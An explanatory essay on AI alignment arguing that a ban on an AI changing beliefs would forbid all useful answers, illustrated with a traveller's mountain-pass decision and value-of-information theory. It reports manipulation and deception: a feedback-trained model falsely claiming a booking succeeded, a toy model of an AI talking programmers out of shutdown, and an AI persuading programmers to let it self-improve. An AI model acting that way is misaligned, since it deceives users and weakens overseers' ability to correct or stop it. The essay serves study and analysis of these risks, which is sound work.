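# Why forbidding an AI to change beliefs would also forbid informing people

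## What would a rule against changing beliefs say, and why would anyone want one?

An AI system that talks with people affects what they think. Much of this influence is harmless, but a system could also flatter people or lie to them, and one that understood people well could probably do so without their noticing. A natural safeguard is a ban on belief change, a rule that the AI must not change what people believe. The rule belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their builders and users intend. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to settle first what counts as manipulation. Manipulation is objectionable influence, and people disagree about where influence becomes objectionable.

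A simple objection to the ban is that an AI that obeyed it couldn't inform anyone of anything. The objection matters only if the ban is otherwise worth wanting, and the case for wanting it starts with how designers tell an AI what to do.

### How the person ends up inside the objective

Designers usually give an AI system an objective, some quantity that training pushes up or that the system tries to raise when it picks its actions. Often that quantity depends on what a person thinks or says. A chatbot's score may depend on users' approval, and a household assistant's on whether it does what its owner tells it. A monitoring system's score may depend on the operator's estimate of how things are going, so a rosier estimate raises the score as much as a real improvement would. In all these cases the system can raise its score either by improving the world and letting the person respond or by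 influencing the person directly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *User maximization* (2016), a short entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, put the general point this way: if the thing you tell an AI to optimise includes an interaction with the user, you have told the AI to optimise the user. His example is an AI that picks whichever policy (a plan for how to act in every situation) gives the highest probability of carrying out the user's instructions. Everything turns on where the instructions sit in that formula. Write *i* for the instructions and *π* for the policy. The designer might have meant

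$$\max_\pi \; P(\text{the AI fulfils } i \mid \pi),$$

where *i* is a constant that somebody fixed beforehand. If the owner of a mountain lodge has asked for a clear road by noon, the AI scores by clearing the road. But the designer might have written

$$\max_\pi \; P(\text{the AI fulfils } i(\pi) \mid \pi),$$

where the instructions are whatever the owner ends up asking for, given how the AI behaves. Now a policy that gets the owner to settle for a clear car park may score better than one that attempts the road. Nothing in the second formula marks this as cheating. The parent entry, *User manipulation*, extends the point to any goal whose steps run through programmers or users: unless the designers take specific measures against it, the AI has a reason to optimise those people along the way.

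*How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even an AI with good goals can have a reason to steer people. An AI might need people to do something, which gives it a reason to steer their actions, or its goal might include their states of mind, which gives it a reason to steer those directly. A benevolent AI has the second reason, since it would at least want people to be happy. Letting the AI learn its goals from people doesn't remove the problem. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that such an agent has current values as well as future ones it has yet to learn, and that the conflict between them gives it a motive to manipulate the learning.

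These arguments are about idealised agents, but a similar effect has been deliberately produced in training a real model with simulated users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a recommender system that maximises engagement. Its best strategy may be to nudge people into a very long video series, because people who have spent hours on something tend to continue. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training. The researchers repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users who heard about the failure tended to give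 bad ratings, and the model couldn't fix the tool, so it could only improve its ratings by influencing the user. Over training, it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of going, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book.

In another setting, modelled on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to sway, and the model learned to identify them and behave properly with the rest. The experiment is poor evidence of how often deployed systems do this, because the simulated users were themselves language models, the researchers acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic, and the trained model is tiny by 2026 standards. But it is decent evidence that the incentive is real and that fairly crude training can teach a model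 to act on it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a deployed AI assistant, looking for ones that could leave a user with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgments or actions that weren't really the user's own. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects got thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. The researchers could see only transcripts, so they mostly measured risk rather than harm, and the data can't show that training on approval caused any of it. They also acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. Still, on these figures, an AI scored on its thumbs-up rate would have no reason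 to avoid such conversations.

### Why not just forbid manipulation?

The obvious reply is to forbid only manipulation and allow other kinds of influence. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with outside correction, such as its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. They require that such an AI not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, and add that most goals one could give an AI would give it a reason to do so. Arbital distinguishes deception from manipulation. An AI with the wrong goal might deceive its programmers so that they never notice the goal is wrong, or it might manipulate them into believing that they prefer that goal.

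A small model makes the incentive precise. The AI acts, then the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, then the AI acts again. If they leave the button alone, the AI collects the value of its ordinary work. If they press it, the AI shuts down and collects a fixed amount *c*. Suppose that when the AI behaves honestly its ordinary work is worth *v* and the programmers leave the button alone with probability *q*. A manipulative act costs the AI *χ* in ordinary work but raises the chance that they leave the button alone by *δ*. Comparing the two expected values, manipulation pays whenever

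$$\delta\,(v - \chi - c) > q\,\chi.$$

The left side is the extra chance of carrying on, times how much better carrying on is than shutting down. The right side is what the AI loses by manipulating in the cases where the programmers would have left it running anyway. As a made-up example, let *v* be 10, *q* be 0.5, *χ* be 1, *δ* be 0.4 and *c* be 0. The left side is then 3.6 and the right side 0.5, so the AI talks its programmers out of pressing the shutdown button. Raising *c* above 7.75 removes that incentive. But if *c* is high enough, the AI gains from being shut down and might frighten the programmers into pressing the button. In this toy case, a well-chosen *c* balances the two incentives. Soares and colleagues had no proposal that met all their requirements in general.

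They also warn that the inequality doesn't define manipulation. An AI might spend effort making a new subsystem safe, and the programmers, reassured, might not press the button. That act has the same form, including the effort spent, but nobody would object to it.

Soares and colleagues argue that if an AI's objective penalizes deception but the AI still gains from misleading its programmers, it would look for exotic ways to affect their beliefs that fall outside the designers' definition of deception. Williams and colleagues later saw something that looks similar. When they used other language models as judges to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

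A ban on changing beliefs seems to solve the problem of an AI finding methods that nobody thought to list, because it forbids the change itself, whatever the method. Soares and colleagues probably wouldn't have been satisfied, because they wanted an AI that never had the incentive to change beliefs, and a ban added as a penalty leaves that incentive in place. But the ban specifies an effect, and in principle one can check for an effect without first agreeing on what makes influence objectionable.

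### What exactly would the rule protect?

A person has more than beliefs, though, and it isn't obvious that beliefs are what the rule should protect. Suppose a traveller wants to visit a friend on the far side of a mountain pass. She can drive over the pass or take the train around it, and she thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the road is open. The table shows how good each outcome would be for her.

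| | Road open (0.8) | Road closed (0.2) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Train | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Driving has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and the train is worth 2 whatever the state of the road, so she plans to drive.

For the purposes of the ban, a belief is the probability a person gives to a claim about the world, so her belief here is the 0.8. Her values are what she wants for its own sake, such as time with her friend or not spending a night in a snowdrift, and the worths in the table reflect them. Her plan to drive isn't a value, because it depends on what she thinks about the road. Her belief is based on her world model, the set of variables and relations she uses to represent the world. The variables include the road, last night's snow and the snowplough, and one of the relations is that heavy snow makes a closed road more likely. She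 could check some variables by going to look, but she has to infer others, such as her friend's happiness, from evidence like messages and smiles. A variable she can't observe directly is called a latent variable.

Dividing a person into probabilities and wants is standard practice in research on how machines might learn human values, which usually adds a third component for irrationality. *The Pointers Problem* says the line between beliefs and values is much less sharp than this division implies. That may well be right about people, but the example stipulates a sharp line for the traveller.

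A ban could protect a person's beliefs, values or choices, and each would be a different rule. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might corrupt this person's beliefs by leading them to think the forest is degraded scrubland when it shelters endangered species. It might instead distort their values, without misleading them about the facts, by pressuring them to put economic needs first. Or the person might understand the facts and care about the forest, but the public comment an AI drafts for them might fail to express their position, so that only their action goes wrong. Sharma and colleagues count only distortion, but a ban would forbid any change.

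Each version has an advantage. A rule about values addresses a worry raised by the alignment researcher Max Harms, that an AI built to help people get what they want might manipulate them into wanting things that are easy to supply. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reports that in 2024 Harms suggested something close to such a rule as a stopgap. The AI would be penalised for the difference between a person's values and what they would have been under the null policy, in which the AI does nothing. A rule about choices would protect the traveller's decision to drive, whatever led up to it. A rule about beliefs would act early, since a false belief about the road can spoil her choice without changing her values.

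OpenAI has published a rule close to the belief version. Its *Model Spec* (2024), a first draft of guidelines for how its models should behave, included a default headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", with the instruction to "inform, not influence". In an example from *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and a model following this default might reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade. The default was milder than a ban because it applied to what the model tries to do, and it told the model to present the facts even when they clashed with the user's view. OpenAI also acknowledged that information alone may sometimes influence people. By February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the guidelines had a principle called "Seek the truth together", which warns against steering users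 with an agenda but allows critical feedback.

Under the strict ban, an AI may not alter what a person believes, whatever the AI is trying to do and whether or not the new belief is true. Suppose a traveller is about to leave and asks her AI assistant about the pass. The assistant knows whether the road is open. What may it tell her?

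## Why must a useful answer change what a person believes?

A strict ban would prevent the assistant from telling her whether the road is open. If it tells her the road is open, and she trusts it, her belief that the road is open goes from 0.8 to 1. If it tells her the road is closed, her belief goes to 0. Either answer breaks the rule, which would require the assistant to leave her belief at 0.8, where it was before she asked.

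Nothing here depends on its being a road. The general argument goes:

1. A useful answer helps a person by telling them something about how things stand.
2. An answer can't help in this way if the person would believe exactly the same things, to exactly the same degree, whatever the answer turned out to be.
3. The ban requires that the person believe exactly the same things, to exactly the same degree, whatever the AI answers.
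4. So an AI that obeys the ban never gives a useful answer.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the traveller would be just as confident that the road was open whether the assistant said "open" or "closed", then she is ignoring its answer and didn't need to ask.

### The same argument in bits

Write *H* for the claim that the road is open, *m* for any message the assistant might send, and *P* for the traveller's own probabilities. The ban requires

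$$P(H \mid m) = P(H) \quad \text{for every } m.$$

It has to cover every possible message, because an assistant that sometimes sent a message that moved her would sometimes break the rule. Multiplying both sides by *P*(*m*) gives

$$P(H \text{ and } m) = P(H)\,P(m),$$

which is the definition of statistical independence. As far as she can tell, the assistant's message has nothing to do with the road.

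Information theory measures what a message conveys in bits, where one bit is what you learn from seeing how a fair coin has landed. The average information that the messages carry about the road is

$$I = \sum_{h,\,m} P(h, m)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h, m)}{P(h)\,P(m)},$$

where *h* runs over "open" and "closed". Under the ban every fraction in the sum equals 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the messages carry zero bits. A truthful answer that she trusts does much better. Hearing "open" gives her only log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits, since she mostly expected it, while "closed" gives her log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. Cryptographers use the same independence condition to define a perfectly secret cipher, one where an eavesdropper who intercepts a message is no wiser about its contents than before. An assistant under the ban would have to treat its own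 user as the eavesdropper.

The same is true of vague or unreliable answers. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that when people revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires (as Bayesians do), the expected movement of a belief always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement here is the square of the change in belief, and the uncertainty in a belief *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The traveller starts with an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A conclusive answer removes all of it, and the expected movement is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², which is also 0.16. If the assistant can only show her a blurry webcam that gives the right impression nine times out of ten, whether the road is open or closed, her expected movement and the expected fall in her uncertainty both drop to about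 0.085. A rule that forbids the assistant to move her belief would therefore also prevent it from reducing her uncertainty.

### Silence and deeds

The assistant can break the rule even by staying quiet. Suppose it always warns her when the pass is closed and otherwise says nothing. If she knows this, she can infer from its silence that the pass is open. The table compares this habit with some others, assuming she knows which habit the assistant has.

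| What the assistant does | What she may observe | Her belief that the road is open | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says truthfully whether the road is open | "open" or "closed" | 1 or 0 | 0.72 bits |
| Warns her of every closure | silence or a warning | 1 or 0 | 0.72 bits |
| Warns her of half of all closures, at random | silence or a warning | 0.89 or 0 | 0.27 bits |
| Wishes her a good trip, whatever the road is like | the same wish | 0.8 | 0 bits |
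| Tosses a coin to pick "open" or "closed" | "open" or "closed" | 0.8 either way | 0 bits |

An assistant's actions can inform a user as well as its words can. If it charges her car only on days when the mountain pass is open, she can tell whether the pass is open by checking whether the car is charging. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) models this kind of inference with a seller who has private information about a product's quality and decides whether to pay for a public test. Buyers revise their estimate of the quality when they see whether the seller took the test, and again when they see the result. Sellers who expect a poor result skip the test, so skipping it lowers the buyers' estimate even though the seller has said nothing.

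So the AI can comply only if its behaviour doesn't depend, as far as she can tell, on anything she is unsure about. Taken literally, the ban would forbid even the fixed wish for a good trip, because she learns that the assistant has just wished her one. A defender of the ban would presumably exempt beliefs about the AI's own output, and the argument doesn't depend on those beliefs.

The defender could also try to make silence pass the rule by comparing her belief with what she would have believed under the null policy, instead of with what she believed before. Silence then passes automatically because the AI has done nothing, but it passes even when it misleads. Suppose the assistant has warned her of every closure for years, and today it says nothing even though the pass is closed. She concludes that the road is open and sets off. The assistant has kept the rule, but would have broken it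 by warning her.

### No change on average?

There is a gentler reading of the rule, on which a single answer may move her so long as the possible answers don't push her one way or the other on average. The truthful answer passes this test easily. She expects to hear "open" with probability 0.8 and "closed" with probability 0.2, so the average of the beliefs she might end up with is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8,$$

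which is where she started. This is no accident of the numbers. For anyone who updates correctly,

$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(H \mid m) = P(H),$$

whatever the messages are. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the law with witch trials, in which a woman who fled after a denunciation proved her guilt by fleeing, and one who stayed proved it too, because the devil had supposedly detained her. That can't be right, because if fleeing makes guilt more likely then staying has to make it less likely. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) defends a version of the same law. Once you have given each account of the world a probability, merely contemplating what data might come in tells you nothing new, so it shouldn't change those probabilities.

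On this reading, the rule forbids nothing, not even lies, provided that the listener updates correctly. Suppose the assistant says "open" every day regardless of the facts, and she wrongly trusts it. Before it speaks, she still expects "open" with probability 0.8 and "closed" with probability 0.2, so her average is still 0.8. This satisfies the rule, yet if her 0.8 is about right, she drives towards a closed pass about one day in five.

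Real people don't update perfectly, so their beliefs can shift on average. Augenblick and Rabin examined the forecasts that more than three thousand people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that beliefs moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. This excess movement means that beliefs tend to drift back towards 0.5, which an observer could predict. In practice, a ban on average change would therefore forbid shifts caused by the listener's errors in handling evidence, and an AI could trigger those errors with a perfectly good answer.

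All of these averages use the listener's probabilities, but the AI usually knows more than she does. If it knows that the pass is closed, it knows that a truthful answer will lower her probability from 0.8 to 0, and it has no other outcomes to average over. Kartik and colleagues prove a more general result about two people, Anne and Bob, who start with different beliefs. Under some conditions, which always hold for yes-or-no questions, Anne expects new evidence to bring Bob closer to her starting view, and better evidence to bring him closer still. Bob likewise expects the evidence to bring Anne closer to his own starting view.

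Suppose the assistant has read the weather report and gives the road only a 0.3 probability of being open. If it shows the traveller the blurry webcam, it expects her probability to end up at about 0.53 on average. If it could show her the road itself, it would expect that average to be 0.3. So a ban on average change, computed with the AI's probabilities, is close to the strict ban wherever the AI and the person disagree. It also restricts the wrong assistants, because it lets one that knows no more than the traveller point her to the webcam but stops one that has seen the barrier come down from telling her.

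### An AI that can foresee the reaction

The argument so far has been about information, and it applies to a road sign as much as to an AI. A separate argument applies only to a system that can predict people. Suppose the road is open but icy near the top. The assistant could truthfully say that the road is open, that it is open but icy, or that it is icy but the snowplough has been through. It predicts that the traveller would then put her chance of arriving safely at 0.95, 0.7 or 0.85, respectively. By choosing an answer, it chooses which of these estimates she will believe. Silence is a fourth option, and its effect is also foreseeable. The assistant could avoid choosing her reaction only if every option led to the same one, and then it wouldn't matter much what it said.

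In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an AI will often have to influence a person's decision, because it has to do something. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who saw a warning of five incoming missiles in September 1983 and decided not to pass it on. Armstrong imagines that Petrov would have decided otherwise if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. Knowing this about him doesn't seem to take away his freedom, but it seems worse if somebody served the porridge in order to fix his decision. Armstrong then gives Petrov an AI butler that knows the effect of each breakfast. Whatever the butler serves will affect what Petrov decides, and so will letting him go hungry. Armstrong therefore wants an AI that knows about its influence but doesn't take it into account when it acts. This rule limits how the AI chooses, rather than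 forbidding it to influence the decision.

One reader of the post suggested that the butler could be less manipulative by telling Petrov what it knows about breakfast, so that he could resist the influence if he didn't endorse it. This seems sensible to me, though the reader admits that explanation has limits when the AI is much more intelligent than the person.

 Under the ban, however, the butler couldn't offer the explanation, because the explanation would change what Petrov believes about his breakfast.

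An AI with good intentions still faces this difficulty. *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* describes Albert, an AI with benevolent goals and a very good model of how its programmers think. Albert discovers that a rival AI will soon overtake it and prepares a presentation to persuade the programmers to let it improve itself faster. It tries to make the slides accurate, transparent and free of manipulation. But many different presentations would be accurate, and Albert can predict how each would affect the programmers. *How much can value learning be disentangled* notes that honest explainers and skilled manipulators both simplify, leave things out and stress what will help the listener understand. An AI can manipulate people even through the order in which it presents true facts. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that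 the better you can model someone, the less coherent it is to say that you are or aren't manipulating them.

This argument works even if the assistant's predictions about people are far from perfect. If the assistant merely thinks that one true sentence is more likely than another to reassure the traveller, then by choosing between them it chooses how likely she is to be reassured. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that perfect prediction of people would be impossible in any world with laws of nature like ours, even a deterministic one. That is a reason to distrust thought experiments in which an AI foresees everything.

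Tossing a coin to choose the answer would not let the assistant inform her without changing her belief. If the coin decides between "open" and "closed" and she knows this, the answer doesn't influence her, but it doesn't inform her either, as in the last row of the table. If she thinks the assistant is reporting on the road, a random "open" raises her probability that it is open to 1, just as a real report would, and the assistant has changed her belief for no reason. It would be better to let the coin choose only between true answers, such as "open but icy" and "icy but ploughed", because the assistant would then no longer be aiming at a particular reaction. But her belief would still change, so the strict ban would still forbid it, and somebody would have to decide which sentences went into the draw and with what odds.

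### What gets past the ban

A few kinds of help comply with a ban on changing beliefs, or seem to. An answer that nobody reads changes no beliefs, but it doesn't inform anybody either. Telling the traveller something she is already certain of also leaves her beliefs unchanged and doesn't inform her.

Standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who already gives probability 1 to every logical truth. A mathematical proof can't change such a reasoner's beliefs, so by the measure above it carries zero bits. This result is incomplete as an account of people, who do learn from proofs. The ban protects the probabilities that people actually have, so it would let an AI show a proof only to those who didn't need it. It would exclude, for example, a student who might give a theorem a probability of 0.6 before reading the proof and 1 afterwards.

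The exception is work that the AI does without reporting it. A heating system that keeps the traveller's house at the temperature she expects is useful, though she learns nothing from it. Similarly, an AI could clear snow from a road that she was already certain would be clear. So the argument shows that the ban forbids every useful answer, but not that it forbids every useful machine. A designer who wanted an AI only for unreported work might be able to accept the ban.

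If an AI working silently breaks the snowplough while its operators believe that all is well, the ban on changing beliefs forbids it to tell them. The ban protects their false belief as strictly as it would a true one. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that its programmers could correct, but programmers can hardly correct a fault that the AI isn't allowed to mention.

### Nobody meant it so literally

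A defender of the ban is likely to reply that this argument is aimed at a rule nobody would write. The defender would say that the ban was only meant to stop improper changes of belief, so the assistant may still say whether the road is open, and tutoring software may still teach.

That is a fair reply, and probably what most people who like the rule have in mind. But the ban was attractive mainly because nobody had to define "manipulative", and "improper" is no easier to define. The rule could instead permit only the changes that a person has asked for, but then the assistant couldn't warn a traveller heading for a closed pass unless the traveller asked about it. Or the rule could forbid a list of flagrantly manipulative practices. *How much can value learning be disentangled* suggests this might help, especially with an AI of limited ability, even though it finds no sharp boundary between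 manipulation and explanation. Such a list is a more modest safeguard than the ban, and the AI could still look for practices that aren't on it.

Narrowing the rule by subject is also difficult, because beliefs about different subjects are connected. Suppose the assistant may talk about roads but may not alter the traveller's beliefs about her friend. If the friend has told her, "I'll be away if the pass is open", then telling her that the pass is open also gives her reason to believe that her friend is away.

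Privacy researchers ran into a similar problem. In 1977 Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database shouldn't let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, showed that no useful database can guarantee this in general. In their example, a database gives women's average heights by nationality. Somebody who already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use it to work out her exact height. A database that returned nothing, or only random noise, would protect her perfectly but be useless. Dwork and Naor grant that the snooper in their proof is arguably contrived, and they argue for redefining privacy rather than giving up on it.

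## Why does a useful answer usually change what the person does?

A designer who gave up on protecting beliefs might try to protect choices instead. The assistant could then tell the traveller anything that didn't change what she was going to do. This rule is looser than the ban on belief change, since it lets the assistant tell her that the road is open. But it forbids the answer she most needs, that the road is closed, because she would then take the train.

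Decision theory measures the worth of an answer by its value of information. *Value of Information*, a short entry by Ruby and brook on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, defines this as how much answering a question lets a decision-maker improve a decision. A source of answers has no value in this sense unless at least one of the answers it might give would change the decision.

### What is it worth to know about the road?

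Without an answer, the traveller drives, which she expects to be worth 4. Suppose she can ask the assistant first and knows it will tell her the truth. She expects to hear "open" with probability 0.8, in which case she drives and gets 10, and "closed" with probability 0.2, in which case she takes the train and gets 2. The trip's expected value is now 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so being able to ask is worth 8.4 − 4 = 4.4 to her.

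In general, write *a* for an action, *h* for a state of the world (such as the road being open) and *u*(*a*, *h*) for how good that action would be for her in that state. The value of information is

$$V = \sum_m P(m)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid m)\,u(a,h) \;-\; \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,u(a,h).$$

The first term is how well she expects to do if she waits for the message *m* and then picks whichever action looks best. The second is how well she expects to do if she picks now.

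Let *a*₀ be the action she would pick now. Her later probabilities average out to her present ones, so the second term equals the worth of *a*₀ after each message, averaged over the messages. Putting both terms under one sum gives

$$V = \sum_m P(m)\left[\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid m)\,u(a,h) - \sum_h P(h \mid m)\,u(a_0,h)\right].$$

Each bracket is what she gains, after a particular message, by taking the best action instead of sticking to her plan. It can't be negative, because she can always stick to the plan. If the plan is still the best action after that message, the bracket is zero. So the information is worth something for this decision (*V* > 0) only if she might get a message that makes another action better than her plan.

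For the traveller, the bracket for "open" is 10 − 10 = 0. The bracket for "closed" is 2 − (−20) = 22, and she expects that answer one time in five, so the value is 22 ÷ 5 = 4.4, as before. All of that value comes from the case in which she switches to the train.

Four answers in five therefore only confirm her plan, so the assistant's influence on her wouldn't be visible over a run of clear days. Asking is worthwhile only because the answer might be "closed". If a rule let the assistant speak only when its answer wouldn't change her plan, and she took its silence to mean nothing, *V* would fall from 4.4 to zero. If she knew the rule, she would take silence to mean "closed" and catch the train, so the assistant would still have changed her choice.

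### Why free evidence is worth having

People usually credit the statistician I. J. Good with the result that *V* is never negative, which he proved in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse named Eclipse. You could work out the probability that Eclipse wins using only the fact that the champion jockey is riding, or using everything you know about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence. Ayer's puzzle was why you should then base your bet on the second figure rather than the first.

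Good proved that you can expect to do at least as well with more evidence as without it, provided that getting it takes no money, time or effort. The proof works because picking the best action for each possible result can't do worse than picking a single action for all of them. He also counted looking through your own records as an observation, so the theorem covers reminders as well as new information.

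The gain is strictly positive exactly when no single action is among the best after every result. Torsell says that it is strictly positive unless the set of best actions is the same after every result, which isn't quite right. Suppose one weather report makes driving and taking the train equally good, and another makes driving better. The sets of best actions differ, but the traveller can drive in both cases and lose nothing, so the reports are worth nothing to her.

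Several people had the idea before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a similar theorem in a note he left unpublished, and L. J. Savage included one in a 1954 book. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Her examples include a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only if the weather is fine.

Hosiasson also gave an argument about actual gains instead of expected ones. If a bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen, then over a series of bets the bettor does at least as well with more evidence as with less. The traveller's expected gain of 4.4 is also her actual average gain if the pass is open on four days out of five. If it is open on only three days in ten, a truthful answer gains her 0.7 × 22 = 15.4 on average, although she still expects only 4.4.

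### Which source is better?

The number of bits in a message is a poor guide to its value. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), an early paper in decision analysis, considers a company bidding for a contract. The company knows only that the work will cost between 0 and 1 (in millions, say) and that its rivals' lowest bid will be between 0 and 2. Every value in each range is equally likely, and the two amounts are independent. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of about 0.28.

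Learning the cost would raise this expected profit by only about 0.01. Learning the rivals' bid would double the expected profit, because the company could then bid just below it, or stay out if it was too low to beat profitably. Yet learning either number to the nearest hundredth of its range gives the company about the same number of bits. Knowing the rivals' bid is worth much more because it lets the company change its own bid much more profitably.

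The same thing happens in the mountain road example. The traveller does better to drive than take the train if her probability that the road is open is above 22/30, or about 0.73. Suppose a contractor also gives the road a 0.8 probability of being open and must decide whether to send a snowplough. He earns 1 from the trip if the road is closed and loses 5 if it is open, so he sends the plough only if he is at least five-sixths sure that the road is closed. The table shows how much four sources of information are worth to each of them.

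| Source | Average information | Worth to the traveller | Worth to the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful "open" or "closed" | 0.72 bits | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| A webcam that is right 90% of the time | 0.36 bits | 3.32 | 0 |
| A warning of half of all closures, at random | 0.27 bits | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| A webcam that is right 55% of the time | 0.005 bits | 0 | 0 |

The worse webcam moves the traveller's belief to 0.83 if the road looks open and 0.77 if it looks closed. Both are above 0.73, so she drives either way. A rule protecting her choice would therefore allow the assistant to show her this webcam, though it wouldn't help her choose. The better webcam conveys more bits than the occasional warning and is more useful to the traveller. But it never makes the contractor sure enough to send the plough, so he should prefer the warning.

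The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. His *Comparison of Experiments* counts one source as more informative than a second if it lets you do at least as well as the second would in every decision problem. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test, which is whether you can produce the second source from the first by adding randomness.

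The truthful answer passes this test against the better webcam, because anyone who has it can imitate the webcam by rolling a ten-sided die and reversing the answer whenever a 1 comes up. So nobody who uses evidence correctly could do better with the webcam than with the truthful answer. They can also imitate the warning by tossing a coin whenever the answer is "closed" and keeping quiet if it lands tails. But adding randomness can't turn either the webcam or the warning into the other, so the traveller and the contractor can reasonably disagree about which is more useful.

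Blackwell first proved that the definition and the test agree when only two states are possible, such as a road being open or closed. Others then proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. QuantEcon adds a third equivalent test, which is whether one source reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as the other on every reasonable measure of uncertainty. A larger reduction on a single measure, such as bits, isn't enough to show that a source is better.

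A helpful AI often can't tell which of two facts is more useful without knowing what the listener is deciding and what they want. It has to choose what to include because real people have limited time and patience. With an ideal listener, it could avoid the problem by always giving the complete answer, which would be more useful than any part of it.

### Help that doesn't work by changing a choice

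The value of information measures only one kind of usefulness. If the assistant says "open", the traveller drives as planned but may enjoy the drive more because she isn't worrying about the barrier. The formula leaves this out, because a drive over an open road scores 10 whether or not she worries. The score could depend on her beliefs as well as her actions, but then Good's proof would no longer apply, and she might reasonably prefer not to hear news that would spoil her day and that she could do nothing about.

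People also ask questions out of curiosity. The traveller might want to know how the pass got its name, and the answer would be useful to her in an ordinary sense even if it never affected what she did. A rule that forbade only changing people's choices would permit such answers, and reassurance too, so it wouldn't silence the assistant as a ban on changing beliefs does. It would still prevent the assistant from helping her choose better.

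A fact that doesn't affect one decision may affect a later one. Once the traveller is on the train, news that the pass is closed can't improve her outward journey, but it could change her return if she plans to drive home in her friend's car. In principle, the value of information includes its effect on whole sequences of decisions, though this quickly becomes intractable to calculate. A rule protecting people's choices would therefore have to specify which future choices it covers. If it covered only today's plan, the assistant could change tomorrow's without breaking the rule. If it covered all future choices, it might prevent the assistant from telling her even the name of the pass, since few facts are certain never to matter.

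Good's theorem also assumes a listener who updates correctly. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse through fog of what may be the barrier, which changes the listener's probabilities without making her sure of anything. But she still has to revise those probabilities correctly. Suppose the traveller looks at the webcam that is right 55% of the time and trusts it as if it were right 90% of the time. She will take the train whenever the road looks closed, which happens 47% of the time, although driving is still slightly better on those days. On average, she ends up about 0.46 worse off than if she had not looked.

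In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's general conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof assumes. Among other things, it assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't affect anything the decision depends on. A poker player who peeks at a rival's cards learns something, but a rival who notices will play differently, and the player may end up worse off than if they hadn't peeked. An assistant can cause the same problem by informing one party to a negotiation in front of the other.

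The formula also assumes that the listener's values stay the same, since it uses the same worths *u*(*a*, *h*) before and after the message. London and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that standard decision theory allows for uncertainty about facts but treats values as fixed. If a conversation with the assistant left the traveller caring less about her friend, we couldn't tell from the formula whether to score the result by her old values or her new ones.

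### Could an AI choose facts by their value to the user?

The value of information might seem to separate explaining from manipulating. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong objected that an AI rewarded for improving people's understanding is still being rewarded for producing particular mental states. One commenter replied that by this standard, a teacher who wants a student to understand something is manipulating the student. The commenter suggested that the AI's objective needn't mention mental states. The AI could use a rough model of the user's beliefs and preferences to estimate the value of information of various facts and choose which to share.

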